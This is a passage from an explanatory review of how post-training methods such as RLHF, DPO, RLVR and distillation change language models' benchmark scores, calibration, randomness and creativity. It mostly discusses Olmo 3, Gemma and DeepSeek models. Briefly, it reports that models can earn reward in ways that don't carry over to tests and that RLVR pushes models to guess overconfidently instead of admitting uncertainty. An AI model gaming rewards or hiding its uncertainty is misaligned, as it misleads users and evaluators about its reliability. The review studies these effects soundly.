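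Their explanation for why averaging works is that the two models rely on partly different features, meaning clues in the input. One model might recognise a dog by its shape and another by its fur. If each clue sometimes fails, a model that combines both sets is less likely to find that all its clues have failed at once. In a simplified model with one layer, they calculated how much more averaging helps when two tasks are similar than when they are unrelated. If each model uses *n* features, *n*<sub>o</sub> of them shared, and each feature fails with probability *p*, the extra gain in accuracy is

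*F*(√2(1 − *p*)*n* / √(*n* + *n*<sub>o</sub>)) − *F*((1 − *p*)√*n*),

where *F* is a cumulative distribution function, which never decreases. If the models share all their features, *n*<sub>o</sub> equals *n*, the two terms are equal and the extra gain is zero. The fewer features they share, the larger it becomes.

If this account is right, averaging should help most in the early layers, because they handle basic matters such as word meanings, which both chat and reading comprehension need. Averaging only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers did raise both the reward and the task scores. But the theory is still only an analogy for a deep network, and it is a better explanation of why averaging repairs the damage than of how RLHF causes it.

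Lin and colleagues also tried different values of *α* for different layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, an existing model trained with DPO, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. Its win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. Zephyr's developers could therefore have avoided at least some of the tax without making the model less helpful. Averaging did not remove the tax entirely, and all these models were smaller than the ones whose scores rose in Anthropic's tests.

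### Urdu grammar

Post-training can still lower recent models' scores on narrow tests. *UrBLiMP* (2025) tests Urdu grammar with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. Three of the four Gemma 3 base models from Google scored higher than their instruction-tuned versions.

This result doesn't establish that post-training damaged the models' Urdu. If the base and post-trained versions in each pair were equally likely to score higher, the base model would win in at least three of the four pairs almost a third of the time. The format also suits base models, because pretraining trains a model to assign probabilities to text. Post-training changes which sentences a model tends to produce, which can shift these probabilities even if the model writes Urdu as well as before. Bondielli and colleagues' finding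 that rankings of plain statements and prompted answers are not interchangeable is another reason for caution. A fairer test would also have both versions write or correct Urdu sentences.

### Confidence and accuracy

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure of how far a model falls short of this is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Testers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

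ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (|*B*<sub>m</sub>| / *N*) × |accuracy(*B*<sub>m</sub>) − confidence(*B*<sub>m</sub>)|.

Here |*B*<sub>m</sub>| is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

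On part of MMLU, OpenAI measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 for the GPT-4 base model and 0.074 after post-training. The average gap between the probabilities the model gave its answers and how often they were correct therefore grew from less than 1 percentage point to about 7. Average exam scores hardly changed, so comparing them does not show this difference.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found the same pattern in six recent open models (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026). They measured the probabilities that each model gave to the four answer options on MMLU. They tested the post-trained models with and without the chat template to see whether it caused the pattern.

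| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with template | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained without template | ECE, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
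| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rose and calibration worsened in all six. Expected calibration error (ECE) increased by 0.158 on average, and more than four fifths of that increase appeared without the template, so training was the main cause. The larger model in each family had a smaller increase, but its calibration still got clearly worse.

Part of the overconfidence depends on whose answer the model appears to be judging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked post-trained models how confident they were in an answer placed either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. Average confidence in the same answers was 16 to 27 points higher in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers asked. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, so a better prompt can recover some of the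 lost calibration without retraining.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that express high confidence, whatever their quality, so RLHF may cause overconfidence.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that RLVR encourages a model to guess when it is unsure, because expressing uncertainty gets no reward. RLVR can also concentrate probability on a single answer. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a model that always answers A averages 0.6. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% averages 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Training therefore favours always answering A, and the model's probabilities no longer reflect its chance of being wrong.

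The measured effects of RLVR on calibration are less consistent than we would expect from this argument. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) applied RLVR to Qwen3-8B and tested it on one year's AIME, with eight attempts at each question. The model became more accurate, but its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models on factual questions. The reasoning model had a higher ECE than the chat model for Qwen2.5 at 14 billion parameters (0.684 versus 0.598) and about the same ECE at 32 billion. DeepSeek's R1 had a lower ECE than V3 (0.317 versus 0.496).

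The clearest change in those comparisons was that the reasoning models almost never declined to answer. The 32-billion-parameter chat model left 2,492 questions unanswered, and the reasoning model left 63. On the questions that both attempted, their accuracy was nearly the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. A user who prefers "I don't know" to a wrong answer is worse off with the reasoning model, but a test that counts only correct answers would not show this. None of these studies started from a base model, so they show what RLVR adds to earlier post-training and can't show its effect when a base model is compared with its post-trained version.

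It also isn't clear that poor calibration always comes from reinforcement learning. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further instruction tuning reduced the calibration error of a small Qwen3 model from 0.163 to 0.034, while RLVR and DPO made its confidence less reliable. In the comparison by Tu and colleagues, though, Qwen2.5 models trained only to imitate R1's answers were even worse calibrated than those trained with reinforcement learning. The training data may explain the difference. The first study tuned its model on correct answers to the same kinds of task it later tested, which directly trains the model's confidence to match how often it is right, while training on another model's long, confident solutions does not.

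Developers can repair much of the damage from post-training if they measure it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) followed Llama 3.1 8B through instruction tuning and DPO, found it strongly overconfident afterward, and improved its calibration with further fine-tuning.

### Randomness and creative writing

Most benchmark questions have one right answer, so a model isn't penalised for giving the same answer every time. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) uses tasks that penalise such repetition. It compares the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each: Meta's own and three from successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe.

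In the first test, each model gave 1,500 answers to a request for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models slightly favoured 7, while the post-trained models favoured it heavily, as people do, and Meta's post-trained model chose it most of the time. By a standard measure, the post-trained models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. Adjusting the sampling settings to allow for differences in randomness did not remove the gap.

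Asking for ten numbers at once helped, because each number can then depend on the ones before it. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tülu versions spread their numbers more evenly than the base model, but they did so largely by avoiding repeats, so their sequences were still not random. A random sequence of this kind most often has three repeats, and has none only about once in 650 tries. The base models most often produced three repeats, while the post-trained models most often produced none.

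Being predictable is a disadvantage in games against an opponent who can exploit it. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always played the move that would beat the model's most likely choice. They also tested a version of hide and seek in which the program searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

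| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, instruction tuning only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's post-trained version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

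The base model did best in every column. Instruction tuning alone hurt performance less than the full Tülu recipe, which fits the idea that training on preferences or rewards narrows a model's behaviour most. Greater size did not reliably help, since Meta's version did worse at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion in both games. The opponent was unusually harsh because it could see the model's probabilities, which no human player can do, and an application that needs a random move can get one from an ordinary random number generator. The same narrowing matters more when a user samples many answers hoping that one is right.

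Creative writing has no such easy substitute. West and Potts asked the 70-billion-parameter base model and two of its post-trained versions for four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People compared the poems in pairs, and West and Potts used these comparisons to rank 15 poems on each topic, five from each model, by originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, but the most preferred poem on only one and the most pleasant on none.

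This contest was small, but it suggests why post-training might reduce originality. Preference rankings correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, so a reward model trained on judgements like these would have given them little reward.

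## The case that post-training raises scores

Recent open models have gained much more from post-training than GPT-4 did on its exams. Many score 20 to 50 points higher on competition mathematics than their base versions, and some gain almost as much in coding. MMLU scores usually change by only a few points, except in thinking models, which gain more.

### Published pairs

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Kamath, Ferret and colleagues, 2025) gives base and post-trained scores for two generations of Google's open models. Ettinger and colleagues do the same for Olmo 3, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two large models from DeepSeek. The table shows the largest model in each family. The number in brackets is how many solved examples the prompt contained.

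| Model | Test | Base | Post-trained | Change | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | MMLU | 75.2 (5) | 76.2 (0) | +1.0 | Different |
| | GSM8K | 74.6 (8) | 91.1 (0) | +16.5 | Different |
| | MATH | 42.1 (4) | 55.6 (0) | +13.5 | Different |
| | HumanEval | 51.2 (0) | 51.8 (0) | +0.6 | Same |
| | MBPP | 60.8 (3) | 67.4 (3) | +6.6 | Same |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU | 78.6 (5) | 76.9 (0) | −1.7 | Different |
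| | GSM8K | 82.6 (8) | 95.9 (0) | +13.3 | Different |
| | MATH | 50.0 (4) | 89.0 (0) | +39.0 | Different |
| | HumanEval | 48.8 (0) | 87.8 (0) | +39.0 | Same |
| | MBPP | 65.6 (3) | 74.4 (3) | +8.8 | Same |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | MMLU | 76.2 (5) | 86.4 (0) | +10.2 | Different |
| | MATH | 43.8 (few) | 96.2 (0) | +52.4 | Different |
| | HumanEval | 65.8 (few) | 91.5 (0) | +25.7 | Different |
| | MBPP | 59.6 (few) | 68.3 (0) | +8.7 | Different |
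| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MMLU-Pro | 73.5 (5) | 87.5 (not stated) | +14.0 | Unclear |

Both versions received the same number of examples only on the Gemma coding tests. On MMLU, Google compared the probabilities of the answer options for the base models but graded written answers for the post-trained ones. The post-trained Olmo model took HumanEval+ and MBPP+, revised coding tests that check each program more thoroughly than the originals. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval, so Olmo's gain there is probably larger than the table shows. DeepSeek's base and post-trained models had no mathematics or coding tests in common. None of the three developers gives a base score for LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, or for SWE-bench Verified, on which DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 80.6%.

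The Gemma models show that coding gains depend on how developers post-train a model. The base version of Gemma 2 27B solved 84 of HumanEval's 164 problems, and the post-trained version solved 85. The base version of Gemma 3 27B solved 80, but its post-trained version solved 144. Post-training also raised the scores of the smaller Gemma 3 models, from 36.0% to 71.3% at 4 billion parameters and from 45.7% to 85.4% at 12 billion, while the smaller Gemma 2 models gained less than a point. The largest model's gain on MATH grew from 13.5 points in Gemma 2 to 39 in Gemma 3.

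Kamath and colleagues credit a new post-training recipe for the higher scores. It combined distillation from a large post-trained model with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct mathematics answers and working code, and also used rewards learned from human feedback. They changed several things at once, including the pretraining data, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

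Gains on knowledge benchmarks are less consistent. The Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters lost between 1.5 and 2.6 points on MMLU after post-training, but gained 14 to 15 points on MMLU-Pro, which requires more reasoning. The base models were shown five solved examples and also wrote out their reasoning on MMLU-Pro, so the chance to write out reasoning can't alone explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues studied thousands of open models and found only small gains on MMLU-Pro when models had to choose an option without writing anything. These results suggest that post-training mainly helped models work through the questions.

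Post-trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models scored 2 to 6 points higher on MMLU than their base models in the calibration study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, which compared option probabilities for both versions. Gemma 3 27B gained 1.5 points in that study but lost 1.7 in Google's evaluation, so even the direction of a small MMLU change can depend on the test format.

Some Gemma 3 scores fell by more than this. On ECLeKTic, which tests whether a model can use facts learned in one language to answer questions in another, the 27-billion-parameter model dropped from 24.4 to 16.7, although only the base version's prompts included solved examples. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long inputs, the 12-billion-parameter model dropped from 80.7 to 57.1 on inputs of 128,000 tokens.

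### The same tests across model families

Developers choose their own prompts and graders, which makes it hard to compare gains between model families. Ettinger and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing other developers' models alongside Olmo 3. They used one set of procedures for base models and another for post-trained ones, so the two versions of each model were still tested differently, but the difference in testing was similar for every family.

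The table compares their results for 12 base models, rounded to whole numbers. "Direct" means a post-trained model, or a setting of one, that answers without a long chain of reasoning first. The base MMLU scores are averages of the scores for four groups of subjects.

| Base model | MATH, base | MATH, direct | MATH, thinking | MMLU, base | MMLU, direct | MMLU, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
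| Apertus 8B | 13 | 22 | – | 64 | 63 | – |
| Apertus 70B | 17 | 36 | – | 69 | 70 | – |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19 | 30 | – | 64 | 62 | – |
| OLMo 2 32B | 31 | 49 | – | 75 | 77 | – |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 28 | 67 | – | 64 | 64 | – |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39 | 52 | – | 76 | 76 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47 | 87 | – | 80 | 75 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46 | 71 | – | 74 | 77 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 57 | 80 | – | 83 | 85 | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 52 | 82 | 95 | 79 | 80 | 85 |
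| Olmo 3 7B | 40 | 87 | 95 | 67 | 69 | 78 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 44 | 93 | 96 | 76 | 81 | 86 |

MATH scores rose in every case. The direct models' median gain was about 24 points on MATH but only about 1 on MMLU, where changes ranged from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 5. The three thinking models gained between 6 and 11 points on MMLU. The usual description of small knowledge gains and large mathematics gains therefore fits direct models well but understates thinking models' MMLU gains.

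Gains on MATH varied much more between model families than between sizes within a family, ranging from 9 points for the smaller Apertus model to 55 for the smaller Olmo 3 thinking model. The larger Apertus and OLMo 2 models gained more than the smaller ones, while the two Qwen 2.5 models gained about the same amount.

Some coding gains in the same data are probably artefacts. The Granite base model scored 0.0% on HumanEval but 48.5% on MBPP. Both benchmarks consist of short Python problems, and a model that can solve almost half of one set can presumably solve some of the other, so the zero most likely comes from a problem with the prompt or the grading. The post-trained version scored 64.0% on HumanEval+, but most of that apparent gain may have little to do with coding ability.

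### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Ettinger and colleagues published results after each stage of training, because comparing only the first and last versions of a model doesn't show which kind of training raised its scores. Their Think recipe starts with instruction tuning on about 2.3 million examples that include long chains of reasoning, continues with DPO and ends with reinforcement learning. The last stage is mostly RLVR, but it also uses another language model to score ordinary chat. The team released Olmo 3 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

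The table tracks the 32-billion-parameter model's scores. IFBench resembles IFEval but tests constraints that the team kept out of training. PopQA tests knowledge of facts, many of them about obscure people and things. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to a reference model's.

| Test | Base | Instruction tuning | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
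| MATH | 43.8 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 | – | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| HumanEval, then HumanEval+ | 65.8 | 90.0 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | – | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 77.6 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 88.6 |
| MMLU | 76.2 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA | – | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| IFEval | – | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | – | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
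| AlpacaEval | – | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Instruction tuning accounts for almost all the improvement on MATH, HumanEval and MMLU. After that stage, MATH scores had little room left to rise, but scores on harder tests kept rising. DPO raised LiveCodeBench by 6 points and AIME by 4.5, and reinforcement learning added another 7.4 points on AIME. Reinforcement learning also nearly doubled the score on IFBench, a test of instruction following.

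Each later stage lowered some scores. DPO lowered both instruction-following scores by about 3 points, and reinforcement learning lowered PopQA by 6 points and AlpacaEval by 9.5. At 7 billion parameters, DPO lowered the MATH score from 94.4% to 92.4%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 95.1% but lowered the AIME 2024 score from 74.6% to 71.6%. The AIME drop is less certain because that test has only 30 questions.

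Training on only one kind of task can lower scores on others. When Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to instruction-following problems, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. Adding mathematics, coding and chat tasks kept AlpacaEval scores high without reducing the IFEval gain. Mixed training produced lower rewards than single-task runs, but final test scores were about as good or better. They suggest that mixing tasks makes it harder for a model to earn reward in ways that don't carry over to the tests.

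DPO and reinforcement learning each raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, and using both raised it more. The average over ten tests rose from 70.1% to 72.7% with DPO alone, 71.9% with reinforcement learning alone and 74.1% with DPO followed by reinforcement learning. Each result comes from one run, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

### Reinforcement learning on a base model

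DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, is the best-known example of reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. DeepSeek trained its V3 base model without instruction tuning or worked solutions to imitate. It used a fixed prompt instructing the model to reason before answering. Two rules, rather than a reward model, determined the rewards: one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between the required markers.

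R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% at the start of this training to 71.0% at the end, from about 5 of the 30 questions to about 21. Choosing the most common of 64 answers to each question raised the final score to 86.7%. The 55-point gain is about five times its standard error, even on such a short test. During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no rule directly rewarded length. The answers were often hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added instruction tuning when it built R1.

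The training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), compares a model's answers with one another. For each problem the model writes a group of *G* answers, and a program gives each one a reward *r*. In the version that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3, the value of answer *i* to the training process is

*A*<sub>i</sub> = *r*<sub>i</sub> − (*r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *r*<sub>G</sub>)/*G*.

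Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if *A* is negative. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so *A* is 0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The original method also divides *A* by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The Olmo team dropped that step because it gave too much weight to problems that were very easy or very hard for the model.

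If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO therefore can't teach a model to solve a problem it never gets right, at least until practice on other problems produces a first success. R1-Zero's base model could already solve some AIME questions, so it had some ability for training to improve. The Olmo team discards groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong. For the smaller Think model, it also removed problems that the model already solved more than 62.5% of the time.

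DeepSeek has not published the V3 base model's training data, so other researchers can't check how much similar mathematics it contains. The Olmo team built models of this kind from a documented base model and removed reinforcement learning problems that overlapped with the earlier training data.

### Longer reasoning

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. By writing out intermediate steps, it can do more computation before it answers and refer back to earlier results. A few solved examples may prompt a base model to write a short solution, but thinking models often write thousands of tokens, trying several approaches and checking their work.

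The Olmo 3 Instruct models are direct evidence of how much this matters. Ettinger and colleagues made them by further training the instruction-tuned Think models to give shorter answers without a separate chain of reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, scores fell from 66.2% to 8.2% on AIME 2025, from 95.6% to 74.4% on MATH and from 85.3% to 79.0% on MMLU. The BBH score fell to 69.0%, almost 9 points below the base model's, though only the base model was given solved examples.

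The extra training may have erased some mathematical skill as well as shortening the answers. If so, DPO and reinforcement learning restored much of that skill, raising the Instruct model's AIME score to 57.9%. Part of this recovery may have come from longer solutions, because reinforcement learning allowed answers of up to 16,000 tokens and the Olmo team notes that MATH and AIME scores rise with answer length.

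DeepSeek-V4-Pro allows a closer comparison because the same post-trained model can answer with no thinking, high effort or maximum effort, and *DeepSeek-V4* gives results for all three settings. HMMT is a university-run mathematics contest for school pupils, and SimpleQA-Verified consists of short factual questions. The base model's prompts included 5 solved examples for MMLU-Pro and 25 for SimpleQA-Verified.

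| Test | Base | No thinking | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | – | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | – | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| GPQA (science) | – | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5 | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 55.2 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |

Thinking at high effort nearly tripled the HMMT score but raised MMLU-Pro by only 4 points. Its effect on SWE-bench Verified was also modest, perhaps because a model working through a codebase already takes many steps before submitting a fix. Answer length alone doesn't explain these differences, because DeepSeek trained the model separately for each level of effort, with different penalties for long answers. It also limited the no-thinking setting to a context of 8,000 tokens on the reasoning and knowledge tests, which may have cut some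 solutions short.

On the factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified, by contrast, the post-trained model scored 10 points below its base model without thinking, and exceeded the base score only at maximum effort. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the same pattern. Its base model scored 30.1%, and the post-trained version scored 23.1%, 28.9% and 34.1% at the three levels of effort. Solved examples may have helped the base models, and a post-trained model loses points if it declines to answer when unsure. Still, these scores give little reason to think that post-training taught either model many new facts. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, but it may help with recall by letting the model consider several candidates.

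### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Longer answers are useful only if the extra reasoning is sound. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) encourages sound reasoning by rewarding attempts that reach a correct answer. For Olmo 3, programs check mathematics, code and constraints such as a required format. The Think models were trained on about 105,000 varied problems, including ordinary chat.

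The two Olmo 3 releases isolate the effect of more training unusually well, because Ettinger and colleagues kept the same problems and method between 750 and 2,300 steps. AIME 2025 rose by 5.6 points, IFEval by 4.8 and IFBench by 20.5, while MMLU rose by 1 and LiveCodeBench hardly changed. Scores were still improving when the team ran out of computing time and stopped.

The uneven gains are consistent with the mix of training problems. Nearly 29% of the problems were instruction-following tasks, and about the same share were mathematics. No part of the training specifically targeted recall of obscure facts, and the score on PopQA, which tests such recall, fell slightly.

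Developers now extend this approach to tasks that no simple program can grade. DeepSeek-V4 grades its own answers to such tasks against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it in both answering and grading. Its own grading replaces the separate reward model that older RLHF systems used. The criteria make grading more systematic, but the grader can still be wrong, unlike a correct answer key in mathematics.

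### New data and stronger teachers

Post-training also gives a model new text to learn from. Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote much of the reasoning in Olmo 3's instruction-tuning data. The data included 753,000 mathematics examples, many of them different solutions to the same problems. Some of Olmo 3's gains therefore came from copying the methods of models that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

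Training a model to prefer a stronger model's answers over a weaker model's can raise its scores even when imitating the stronger model's answers lowers them. Ettinger and colleagues trained an early 7-billion-parameter Think model further on answers from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, and its average over ten tests fell from 70.3% to 64.5%. They suggest that these answers were weaker than the data the model had already learned from. When they instead used DPO to make the same answers more likely than answers from a tiny Qwen3 model, the average rose to 72.9%.

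DeepSeek uses a different method to combine several teachers. It first trains specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, each with instruction tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It then trains one student model to match more than ten of these specialists. The student writes its own answers, and the specialists supply their probabilities for each next token. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the quantity to minimise as

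*L*(*θ*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub> ‖ π<sub>i</sub>),

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the student, π<sub>i</sub> is specialist *i*, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is that specialist's weight. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they match. Because the student trains on its own answers, it learns what a specialist would do next after the student's own mistakes, which it could not learn from a fixed set of perfect solutions.

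Data can raise a score without teaching the subject being tested. In a small experiment with a model from the previous Olmo generation, the team started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 examples of following precise instructions. IFEval, which tests this skill, rose from 35.7% to 70.4%, but MMLU also rose, from 52.4% to 64.1%. The added examples are unlikely to have taught the model much about MMLU subjects such as law or medicine. They probably helped it finish its reasoning and give an answer in the form the grader expected. The team also added a set of problems with verified solutions, which had the more obvious benefit of raising MATH from 74.6% to 82.0%.

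*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) suggests that data now matters more to DeepSeek than new training methods. The company used the same basic post-training methods as for DeepSeek-V4, and its substantive changes were to the data. It automatically generated more tasks and built more environments where the model could practise using software.

### The argument that post-training adds ability

The Gemma models provide some of the clearest evidence that post-training adds ability. The 27-billion-parameter base versions of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 scored within 3 points of each other on HumanEval and within 8 on MATH. After post-training, Gemma 3 led by 36 points on HumanEval and 33 on MATH. If base scores accurately measure what the models learned in pretraining, most of the final difference came from post-training. Defenders of the elicitation view can reply that Gemma 3's base model had abilities its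 scores did not show, or that Gemma 2's post-training failed to bring out abilities its base model had.

The first reply is harder to defend when a base model has had help with the format. Google gave its base models four solved examples on MATH and let them write out their reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a better prompt can still raise a base model's score a great deal, but in their search SmolLM3's post-trained version stayed ahead by more than 20 points on both GSM8K and IFEval.

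Small improvements in each step can also produce large improvements on a whole problem. Suppose a solution needs 30 steps, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole solution is then right with probability *p*<sup>30</sup>, which is about 4% at *p* = 0.9 and about 74% at *p* = 0.99. A base model could therefore be able to apply each technique a problem requires and still almost never solve it. Training that makes each step more reliable, or improves the model's ability to find and correct mistakes, would let it solve such problems much more often. Real steps are not independent or equally difficult, but the calculation shows why gains could be much larger on AIME than on questions that need only one fact.

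Gains that carry over to new tasks are stronger evidence than gains on the training tasks. Reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3's score from 34.4% to 68.1% on IFBench, which used constraints the model had not practised. Learning to reason at length also helped models that later answered directly. Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Instruct model with and without an earlier stage of instruction tuning on long reasoning. The earlier stage raised the model's average over ten tests from 44.5% to 47.8% and its MATH score from 60.3% to 65.9%. It had little effect on the length of the answers, so longer answers can't explain the improvement, but the extra training examples may have helped for reasons other than the long reasoning in them.

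Developers don't consistently distinguish between adding abilities and eliciting them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes post-training as a way to "elicit" reasoning and the use of software tools, but also credits larger-scale reinforcement learning with extending the model's capabilities. Both descriptions can be true if a base model occasionally produces a correct solution and training makes it do so reliably. That is a new ability for someone who needs a correct answer on the first attempt. It counts as elicitation only under a broader definition of ability, which requires just one success in many attempts.

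## Whether the base model was tested fairly

A base model can work out the right answer and still be marked wrong because the prompt was unfamiliar or the grading program failed to recognize its answer. These losses make post-training look more effective than it was. Researchers have measured them by changing one step of a test at a time. On some multiple-choice tests, a fairer procedure removes most of the reported gain from post-training. In mathematics and software repair, it can remove half or more, but gaps of 10 points or more often remain.

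### Finding the answer in the text

Models trained on mathematics often learn to put the final answer in a box, using a typesetting command such as `\boxed{B}`. Many answer extractors look for that box first. If the base model writes "the answer is B" and the post-trained model uses the box, the post-trained model can score higher without giving better answers.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measures how much this matters. It compares base models with versions that other researchers had trained using RLVR, without instruction tuning in between. That training rewarded correct mathematics, so the main tests come from outside mathematics: MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

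One ARC-Challenge question asks for a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The RLVR version ends with the letter B in a box. Both are right, but an extractor that recognizes only boxed answers marks only the RLVR version correct.

Lyu scored the same responses with two kinds of extractor. One, *h*, came from public testing code. The other, *ω*, accepted any clearly stated answer, whether it was in a box or followed words such as "the answer is". Writing acc(*m*, *e*) for the accuracy of model *m* as measured by extractor *e*, the definitions are

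reported gain = acc(RLVR, *h*) − acc(base, *h*),

fixed-extractor gain = acc(RLVR, *ω*) − acc(base, *ω*),

format share = (reported gain − fixed-extractor gain) / reported gain.

The format share is the part of the reported gain that disappears when the fixed extractor, *ω*, reads both models' responses. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the gain was 30.6 points with an extractor that read only boxed answers and 9.8 points with *ω*, so the format share was (30.6 − 9.8)/30.6, or 68%. Other public extractors gave different results for the same responses.

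| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain after RLVR, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Fixed extractor | A box or a clear statement in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line that starts with "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Even 9.8 points is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses, compared with 7 of the RLVR model's. Many of the 56 wrote out the chosen option in full on its own line, which the extractor did not recognise. Language models graded the responses to a sample of 80 questions and marked each version right 90% of the time. On this test, RLVR may have improved the answers very little.

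The same problem appeared across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In 46 comparisons, each combining a model pair, a test, a prompt and an extractor, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The overall format share was 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%. Lyu included only comparisons with a clear reported gain, and counting every non-zero change lowers the share to 75%.

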